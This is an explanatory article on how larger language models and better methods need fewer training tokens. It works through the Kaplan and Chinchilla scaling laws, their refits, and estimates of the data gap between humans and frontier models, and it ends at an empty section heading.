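# Larger models learning more per example and trends in algorithmic data efficiency

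## What data efficiency is and how the gap with humans is counted

Data efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, researchers call it sample efficiency. Machine-learning systems are usually much less data-efficient than people. A person learns to talk, read and argue from the language they encounter in childhood, while a large language model is trained on more than a hundred thousand times as much. Larger networks need fewer examples than smaller ones, and better training methods reduce the number further. Researchers disagree about whether these savings will close the gap with humans, and about what the gap means.

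### Training, loss and power laws

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process any one piece of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

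Text enters the network as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training starts from random parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. This process repeats, over 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's case. One full pass through the training data is an epoch.

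Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

As data grows, loss tends to fall along a power law. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives this as L = E + B / D^β, where D is the amount of data, B and β are constants fitted to measurements, and E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Suppose E is 1.5, β is 0.3, and a network trained on 1 billion tokens has a loss of 2.5, which is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times the data divides that excess by 10^0.3, or about 2. The loss is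 then 2.0 at 10 billion tokens, 1.75 at 100 billion, and about 1.63 at a trillion, so each tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by about half as much as the previous one.

### Why a multiplier needs a baseline and a target

People often state an improvement in data efficiency as a multiplier, which is how many times more data a named baseline method would need to match a given result. The multiplier depends on both the baseline and the result, so "ten times more data-efficient" means almost nothing unless both are stated. Suppose a new training method reaches a loss of 2.0 with 1 billion tokens, and the baseline needs 10 billion. The multiplier is 10. If the new method reaches 1.8 with 10 billion tokens and the baseline needs about 55 billion, the multiplier at that loss is 5.5. Comparing the new method with a badly tuned network that needs 20 billion tokens to reach 2.0 would raise the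 first multiplier to 20.

Efficiency comparisons also depend on what each figure measures. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot credits Kimi K3 with roughly a 2.5-fold gain in "overall scaling efficiency" over its earlier model Kimi K2. The baseline is clear, but scaling efficiency usually refers to computation, and the figure can't be converted into a number of tokens saved. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) uses a different unit of data for each domain, counting images for vision, words for language and timesteps for games, and warns that only systems within the same domain are directly comparable.

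### Data against compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Training for ten epochs on a text instead of one uses ten times the compute but no additional data. If the extra epochs lower the loss, the developer has gained data efficiency by using more compute.

*The scaling inconsistency*, a blog post on OpenAI's early scaling laws, uses two symbols to distinguish the data limit from the compute limit. L(D) is the best loss possible with D data points, however large the model. L(C) is the best loss possible with a compute budget C, split optimally between a bigger model and longer training. Most developers have worked near the compute limit because they had more text than they had the chips to train on.

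Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more data to save compute. Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in 2022, and Llama 3-70B, which Meta published in 2024, both have about 70 billion parameters. The research group Epoch AI lists 1.4 trillion training tokens for Chinchilla and 15 trillion for Llama 3-70B. Training on more text improves a model of fixed size without increasing the compute needed to run it, so a company with plenty of text has good reason to use it. In any comparison with humans, a model's token count therefore reflects how much text its developer chose to use. The model might have reached the same loss with much less if text had been scarce.

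### Total and marginal data

The data a learner needs can be counted as total data, which is everything it has ever received, or as marginal data need, which is what it requires for one more skill once it is trained. A reply to *Is GPT-3 already sample-efficient*, a question on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's 2020 model, relies on this distinction. According to the reply, GPT-3 was very inefficient to train up to its level but could then take on new text tasks with little extra data. Another reply cited OpenAI's guidance for further training of GPT-3, which recommended at least 500 examples, seen once or twice.

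In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that adding a skill to a model still takes an enormous amount of data. Patel writes that each new skill requires worked examples and grading rubrics from at least hundreds of human experts, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. During reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

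These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of learning. A large model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Making it dependable at a whole trade has so far taken further training, which is what the experts are needed for. Any estimate of "marginal data need" should therefore also specify a target level of performance, since professional reliability can require thousands of times more data than a passable attempt.

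Frank measured something close to marginal need for one narrow skill, learning words. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, a child's ability to produce words grows with the logarithm of age, multiplied by a factor κ (kappa). Every exposure to a word counts the same at any age if κ is 1, and later exposures count for more if κ is higher. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

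Frank then trained networks of the GPT-2 type on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. A matching measure, computed for each word, clustered around 1, meaning that the networks did not get better at learning words as they learned more of them. They differed from children in this respect on equal data, but they were small and started untrained, and Frank notes that learning from examples in the prompt usually emerges only after vastly more text than a child receives. Little can be inferred from this result about how much additional data a model needs to learn something new after it has read trillions of tokens. Children's memory and processing speed also mature over those years, so practice with language may not explain all of their acceleration.

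### The headline gap

Patel's comparison of total tokens is the simplest way to measure the gap. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words in eighteen years, or roughly 200 million tokens. (Tokens are a bit shorter than words, so the true count is somewhat higher, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A total of 20 trillion is 100,000 times the person's, and 200 trillion is a million times. The ratio is 165,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which trained on 33 trillion tokens, and 750,000 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose 150 trillion is the largest entry in Epoch AI's list.

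The number of words a person takes in is less certain than the number a model is trained on. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, an older estimate that gives 197 million over eighteen years, almost the same as Patel's figure. Frank estimates that children receive 100,000 to 1 million words a month. At that rate, the total over eighteen years would be 22 to 216 million, with Patel's figure near the top of the range. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early development, compared with 1 to 10 trillion for language models.

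Two further papers give different estimates based on the same 2017 study of children's language environments. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates to between 100 million and 1 billion by the same age. If the human total can be anywhere from 20 million to 1 billion words, the ratio for DeepSeek's model is between about 33,000 and 1.6 million, so the gap is large even at the low end.

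Counting words also treats every word as equally instructive. Companies filter their text heavily before training. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu suspects that they have to, because models do not learn efficiently from unfiltered text. Nobody filters a child's surroundings in that way, so the ratio of word counts may slightly understate the gap between models and humans.

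Counting sensory input changes the ratio far more. Patel estimates that it would bring a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, cutting the gap to a factor of hundreds or thousands. Samuel Knoche's 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* reverses the gap. Knoche estimates that the two eyes supply about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by age twelve. A model trained on 40 trillion text tokens, at about 4 bits each, receives 1.6 × 10^14 bits, a fifteenth as much. Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this sensory input and are as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that the input is not what makes people intelligent. There is no agreed way to convert retinal signals into an equivalent number of words.

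### What people conclude from the gap

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a much better, still undiscovered learning algorithm exists, and expects it to need little compute to run. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues that a retail gaming graphics card would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what human minds do, at human speed. Byrnes treats the brain's own computation as an upper bound, and estimates that its 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information, or about 12 gigabytes, which fits on such a card. Byrnes has since guessed that similar hardware would also be enough for training. The data gap is some evidence that a better algorithm exists, but the low hardware requirement comes from the estimates about the brain,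 as Byrnes acknowledges.

Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency as one of six such problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play. Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years because it still needs six discoveries in basic science, and nobody can schedule those. But we can't infer the timing from the size of the data-efficiency gap with humans, since the ratio today would be the same whether an undiscovered algorithm turned up next year or in sixty years.

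Knoche rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share, arguing that most of the comparisons set a person with two decades of experience and an evolved brain against a network that starts from random numbers. When experimenters changed a simple video game so that its ladders and enemies were no longer recognizable, human players' times rose from under two minutes to over twenty. The brain also has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, and it probably rehearses and plans in ways that developers have not yet built into language models. Knoche grants that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but expects them to resemble existing ones and to need more compute, which counts equally against Byrnes's gaming card and Bouchard's long wait. Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program would learn to drive as well as a human from roughly two years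 of varied experience on the road.

Patel doubts that evolution and size can explain so much of the gap. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes. The genome is too small to encode anything like a trained network, though evolution may well have found good learning rules and good rewards. Researchers have also fitted formulas for how much less data a larger network needs, and the reduction Patel calculates from one of them is far smaller than the gap.

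## Why larger language models need fewer tokens

The best-known early formulas came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Larger models reached any given loss after processing fewer tokens. The number of tokens needed for the same loss fell by a factor of almost 100 between the smallest model and a very large one, which was roughly a million times larger.

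### OpenAI's formula

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a single formula for loss in terms of size and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training set, and the other four symbols are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and loss is proportional to N^(−α_N). Since α_N is 0.076, doubling the model size multiplies the loss by about 0.95. With unlimited model size, loss is proportional to D^(−α_D). Since α_D is 0.103, doubling the data multiplies the loss by about 0.93. Returns shrink if only one of the two grows. A model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty from having too little data.

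"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also examined how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a larger model and more text. In its experiments, the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the amount of text could grow only as the remaining 0.27 power. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger, but trained on only 6.5 times as much text. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers acted accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

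Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results contradicted each other at large scale. To keep larger models from overfitting (learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text), data would have to grow as about the 0.54 power of compute, twice the exponent for data in their rule for allocating compute. A developer who kept following that rule would eventually reach a point where the predicted loss was lower than that amount of data would allow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier.

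### What Chinchilla changed

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, an intermediate model size gave the lowest loss. Smaller models lacked capacity, and larger ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough tokens. The best model size grew as the 0.49 power of compute, and two other estimation methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

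If the exponent is about a half, model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as much text. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters should train on about 20 billion tokens. A model the size of GPT-3 should have trained on 3.7 trillion, twelve times as many as GPT-3 did.

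Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The researchers also compared the two rules on a smaller budget of 10^21 operations. The model sized by OpenAI's rule had about 4.7 billion parameters, and the model sized by their own rule had about 2.8 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

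### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every model, timed for about 130 billion tokens, and had used losses from partway through these runs as the results for shorter ones. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than a run planned to be short would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million, and that the trend in the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

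The small models mattered much more than the schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, noted that OpenAI's parameter counts had left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. That table is a negligible share of a large model, but about half of a model with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes OpenAI had used, and counted parameters in OpenAI's way. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs twice. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

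In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs.

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
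| Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each size, with no decay at all | 0.50 |

The reproduced figure is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI had lowered its raw estimate of 0.88 to correct for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so the smallest models were still warming up when they should have finished training. The final row is evidence against DeepMind's explanation, because the Chinchilla exponent appeared without any learning-rate decay. Decay lowers the loss but hardly changes the best model size.

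Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments the uncounted last layer accounts for less than half of it. In both explanations, OpenAI's exponent came from quirks of small models, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for large ones.

OpenAI's observation that larger models learn more per token still holds, but its claim that data needs grow only as the 0.27 power of compute does not. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still lists the observation as a separate finding from the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Training the best model for a given amount of compute takes much more text than OpenAI thought, though a developer who is short of text can still make up for some of the shortage by using a larger model.

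### The loss formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows how much text size can replace. It is the power law from the previous section with an extra term for size:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the same floor as before. A / N^α is how far the loss of the best possible model with N parameters stays above E, even after unlimited training. B / D^β is the additional loss from training on only D tokens, each seen once.

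The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from one of DeepMind's charts and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with DeepMind's other two methods. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

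A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a size term of 482.01 / (10^9)^0.3478, or 0.357, and a data term of 2085.43 / (2 × 10^10)^0.3658, or 0.356. Adding E gives a loss of 2.53. A model with 10 billion parameters has a size term of 0.160, so it can reach the same loss with a data term of 0.553. Solving 2085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.553 gives D = 6.0 billion tokens, so the larger model needs 3.3 times fewer tokens. The original constants also give 6.0 billion.

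The larger model has ten times as many parameters and is trained on three tenths as many tokens, so training it takes three times as much compute. This is why the Chinchilla correction counts as a gain in compute efficiency.

The saving grows as the target loss gets lower. The 1-billion-parameter model needs 200 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.33, while the 10-billion-parameter model needs 21 billion, a multiplier of almost 10. The smaller model cannot reach a loss of 2.17 with any amount of data, because E and its size term add up to slightly more than that. The larger model can reach it with about 110 billion tokens. Each further tenfold increase in size saves less, however. At the original target of 2.53, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters would reduce the tokens needed only from 6 billion to 4 billion, and no increase in size can reduce them below a certain minimum.

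By the refitted formula, a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters) would need about 630 billion tokens to match what Gopher reached with 300 billion, so Gopher was more data-efficient. Chinchilla performed better because it was trained on nearly five times as much text. Each token took a quarter as much compute to process, so this was possible on a similar compute budget.

### When text is scarce

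In the Chinchilla formula, the data term is the same for models of every size, so if a small model and a large one have been trained on the same number of tokens, another billion lowers their loss equally. The larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss only because its size term is smaller, so its data term can be larger.

At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested whether the two terms really are independent. They used 404 published training results known as Farseer, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and 134 runs of their own. Size and data turned out to interact. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains added up to, and the Chinchilla formula went wrong where models had either very little or very much text for their size. Their alternative adds one constant, k:

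L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k equals 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values of k for these two collections were between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest models in Meta's collection, which were held out of the fitting, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. For the equivalent Farseer runs, it fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

A k below 1 means that extra tokens help larger models more. It also means that extra size helps less when text is scarce, which limits how far parameters can replace text. With the constants fitted to Meta's own runs, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 10 billion tokens to match the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion. The Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs gives about 5 billion. On DeepMind's original measurements, however, Videau and colleagues found k much closer to 1, and their formula predicted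 no better than the Chinchilla formula.

The worked example therefore needs a wide margin of error. Training 10 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens gives 0.6 tokens per parameter, and few of the runs used to fit any of these formulas had a ratio that low. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the losses in those runs were far higher than the formula predicted. A reasonable estimate of the saving in this case is a factor of two to four.

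### Candidate explanations

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of why larger models need fewer tokens, and more than one could be right.

Larger models may need fewer tokens because they can learn rarer patterns. Some patterns in text appear in every sentence, and others appear in one sentence in a million. A small model has room only for the common ones, while a larger model can start learning the rare ones as soon as they appear. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues mention a 2023 theory by Michaud and others that starts from the data in this way. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found some indirect support when they measured loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens. Larger models improved faster over the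 opening tokens, which suggests that they recognise a pattern from less context. But a model could be good at recognising patterns while reading without having needed fewer examples in training.

Larger models also memorise faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess in its original context. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the text, even when every size used the same learning rate. Earlier overfitting does not explain this, because the larger models had generally memorised more of the text by the time their loss on unseen text began to rise. They also forgot less as training went on.

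This is good evidence that a large network retains more from each exposure. It is weaker as an explanation, because the measure also counts as memorised the many tokens that a model can guess correctly from a general knowledge of English. "Larger models memorise faster" therefore partly means that they learn faster. Tirumala and colleagues said that a complete explanation was beyond the scope of their work.

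Mircea and colleagues give the most detailed account of a mechanism. Early in training, a language model's loss quite abruptly starts to fall more slowly. They traced the slowdown to conflicts between examples, where a change to the parameters that improves the prediction of some tokens worsens the prediction of others. The share of these effects that cancelled out rose from 50% to 95% during the slowdown, which on its own cuts progress tenfold. The effects on individual tokens also became smaller, but that cut progress only 1.5-fold.

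Larger models had reached a lower loss by the time their improvement slowed, and they improved faster afterwards. A model with 14 million parameters slowed at a loss of 4.05, and each later doubling of training reduced its loss by about 0.9%. A model with 472 million parameters slowed at 3.16, and each doubling reduced its loss by 2.4%. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, slowed at 2.64 and improved by 3.6% per doubling. A plausible reason is that a network with more parameters has more ways to improve one prediction without disturbing another. If conflict between examples is the bottleneck, a training method that directly reduced it could give a small model some of the data efficiency of a large one, as Mircea and colleagues hope.

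A more mathematical explanation involves width, the number of units in each layer. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its training approaches a simpler process that theorists can analyse exactly, and one might treat a real network as an imperfect version of that limit. Kaplan and colleagues suggested this only in passing, and one of their results is some evidence against it. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 much narrower layers. If width itself mattered, shape should have made more difference at a given number of parameters. Total size seems to matter far more than how the parameters are arranged.

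### Mixture-of-experts and current models

All the formulas above describe dense networks, which use every parameter on every token. Many of the largest current models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks (experts) and pass each token through only a few. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active on any one token, and it isn't obvious which one has to increase for the model to need fewer tokens.

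In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters and the number active on each token both seem to affect how much the model learns from its data. Researchers at Tencent ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and arrived at a formula in which total size and active size are separate factors, alongside the amount of data. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, between a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture finished with the lower training loss while using a seventh as many parameters on each token, so parameters that are inactive most of the time must still help a model learn from limited data.

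The developers reported the result as a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency. They didn't say how many more tokens the dense model would have needed to catch up, so there is no data-efficiency multiplier to compare with those for dense models. The mixture also had almost three times as many parameters in total, and a dense network of that size might have done better still.

Public tests also cover only models much smaller than the largest ones. The biggest network Videau and colleagues used to check their formula had 25 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than a hundred times as many. Applying these formulas to a frontier model means extrapolating a hundredfold in size, and usually from dense networks to mixtures of experts as well.

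## How much data size alone could save

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is twenty times larger than these models, and its size might explain why people need so little data. We can test this with the Chinchilla formula, which gives a loss for a network of any size, even an infinite one.

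### The limit for an infinitely large network

The formula adds a size term, S = A / N^α, and a data term, T = B / D^β, to the floor E. The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model and gives the fewest tokens an infinitely large network would need to match that model's loss.

Compute is proportional to N times D, so a developer on a fixed budget can add 1% to the parameters by giving up about 1% of the tokens. This lowers S by about α per cent and raises T by about β per cent. At the optimum, the two changes cancel:

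α S = β T, so S = (β / α) T

An infinitely large network has no size term. It can therefore reach the same loss with a larger data term, equal to S + T, or (1 + β / α) T. Since the data term is proportional to D^(−β), the number of tokens falls by a factor of

(1 + β / α)^(1/β)

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a limit of 1.840^3.51, or 8.5. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, gives 2.052^2.734, or 7.1. The limit does not depend on A, B, E or the loss, so it is the same for a weak compute-optimal model as for a strong one.

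The limit isn't very sensitive to errors in the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues give both exponents a standard error of 0.02, and changing either one by that much keeps the limit between 6.6 and 7.8. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another refit, based on 115 points recovered from a chart. In that refit, the exponent for the best model size is about 0.50, with a confidence interval 0.045 wide, more than forty times wider than the one DeepMind reported. With β held at 0.3658, the limit stays between 5.9 and 7.5 across that interval. When the two exponents are equal, the limit is 2^(1/β), so a thousandfold saving would require both to be about 0.1 instead of about 0.35.

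### From 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion

A brain-sized network would get only part of this saving. Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters multiplies the size term by 20^(−0.3478), or 0.353, a cut of 64.7%. In a compute-optimal model the size term is 1.052 times the data term, so the data term can grow to 1 + 0.647 × 1.052, or 1.681, times its old value without raising the loss. The number of tokens needed then falls by a factor of 1.681^(1/0.3658), or 4.1. With the original constants, the factor is 4.5.

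According to the refit, compute-optimal training of a 5-trillion-parameter model takes about 75 trillion tokens. The brain-sized network would match the result with about 18 trillion, which is still far more than the 200 million or so that a person encounters by adulthood.

### Why the starting point matters

Both results assume that the starting model is compute-optimal, but developers often train small models far past that point. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than ninety times the recommended 20.

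With the refitted constants, this model's size term is 482.01 / (8 × 10^9)^0.3478, or 0.173, and its data term is 2085.43 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658, or 0.032. Most of its excess loss comes from its limited size. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so it could match this model's loss with a data term of 0.205, about 6.5 times as large. Because 6.5^(1/0.3658) is about 166, it would need only 1/166 as much data, or about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

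| Constants | Size term | Data term | Multiplier at infinite size | Tokens then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) | 0.175 | 0.084 | 55 | 270 billion |
| Original, unrounded | 0.178 | 0.072 | 78 | 193 billion |
| Refit | 0.173 | 0.032 | 166 | 90 billion |

The size term is nearly the same under all three sets of constants. The sets differ in how much a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would still gain from more text, and the fits can't show which estimate is right because the longest training runs behind them used about 500 billion tokens. Rounding the two exponents to two decimal places alone changes the multiplier from 78 to 55.

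Most of the 166-fold reduction in data comes from replacing a small model trained for a long time with a compute-optimal one. Under the refit, a compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss on about 645 billion tokens, 23 times fewer. Increasing the model from there to infinite size reduces the data needed by the usual further factor of 7.1.

It is hard to say where a current frontier model falls between these two cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens, is close to compute-optimal if all 1.6 trillion of its parameters count, and the refit then gives a multiplier of 8. If only the 49 billion parameters active on each token count, the multiplier is 77. Both sizes seem to matter, so the right multiplier is probably somewhere in between. The model received 165,000 times as many tokens as a person. Dividing by 77 reduces that gap to a factor of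 about 2,100, while dividing by 8 reduces it to about 20,000.

The saving nearly disappears at the other extreme, where text is very scarce. If a network with 5 trillion parameters reads only a person's 200 million tokens, once, the formula's data term is 1.92 and its size term is 0.018. Making the network twenty times larger reduces the size term to 0.007, which lets it reach the same loss with about 2% fewer tokens. If the formula held for networks this large and this short of data, the brain's extra size would save it almost no data.

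### Patel's conclusion and the case for size

Patel uses the infinite-size limit, which he rounds to about ten, to argue that scaling cannot account for human learning. People are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than current models, so he concludes that they are on a different scaling curve. According to the formula, an infinitely large network that read a person's 200 million tokens once would have a loss of about 3.7. A compute-optimal model with only about 54 million parameters would match that loss after 1.4 billion tokens.

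Knoche gives size a much larger role. In this account, evolution could not extend childhood indefinitely, but it could add synapses if the brain used more energy, so it produced an enormous network that learns from little data. Developers have had plenty of text and limited compute, so they have generally trained smaller networks on much more data. Knoche compares an estimate of 150 trillion synapses with the 10 trillion parameters rumoured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of fifteen. By the Chinchilla formula, making a compute-optimal model fifteen times larger would cut the data it needs by only about a factor of four. Patel's arithmetic therefore limits how much of the gap size can explain, but it doesn't refute Knoche's whole account, which treats size as one cause among several.

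Geoffrey Hinton has tried training a network with the brain's ratio of parameters to training examples, which he describes in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He counts each synapse as a parameter and each fixation of the eyes as a training example. The brain has 100 trillion synapses and a lifetime has up to about 10 billion fixations, which comes to 10,000 synapses per example. Hinton applied that ratio to MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, by using a network with about half a billion parameters. The network still learned to recognise digits. Hinton's explanation was that it very quickly stopped making errors on the training images, and so stopped learning before it could overfit.

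This shows that a network with far more parameters than examples can still generalise. Hinton described no comparison with a smaller network, so it's unclear from this whether the extra parameters reduced the number of examples needed.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* goes further, proposing to train a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words. Branwen thinks ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that predicts well, which relies heavily on memorised detail, and that a much larger network could reach a more distant solution that captures the underlying rules. Training would repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the network out of a poor solution, then lower it so the network could settle into another.

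Branwen's main precedent is grokking, in which a small network first memorises a set of arithmetic problems and then, after much more training, starts to solve new ones. This is suggestive, but toy arithmetic is very different from language, and Branwen calls the proposal speculative. Branwen found essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, and asks why nobody knows at what size the gain in data efficiency stops. It would take less compute to train small networks on arithmetic and test whether the new schedule makes errors on the hardest problems fall faster with scale.

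The same essay includes some evidence against the view that size is what makes people efficient. Brain volume has a real but surprisingly small effect on human intelligence, and children can lose an entire hemisphere early in development and still do remarkably well. Chimpanzee brains are less than a third the size of human brains, yet chimpanzees often seem competitive with some people. If losing half the synapses does so little harm, having them cannot save much data. This fits the Chinchilla formula, which predicts that S is already negligible for a very large network trained on little text. A defender of the size explanation could reply that the surviving half is still larger than any current model, so we can learn little from these cases about networks with a few trillion parameters.

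Hinton has also drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. In an interview excerpt reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he notes that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections but knew far more than a person does with a hundred trillion. He takes this to suggest that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But knowledge per connection and knowledge per example are different measures, and a learner could do very well on one and poorly on the other. A chatbot has to fit a huge amount of text into relatively few parameters, while the brain has far more synapses and learns from far less text.

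### Self-driving cars and the onboard computer

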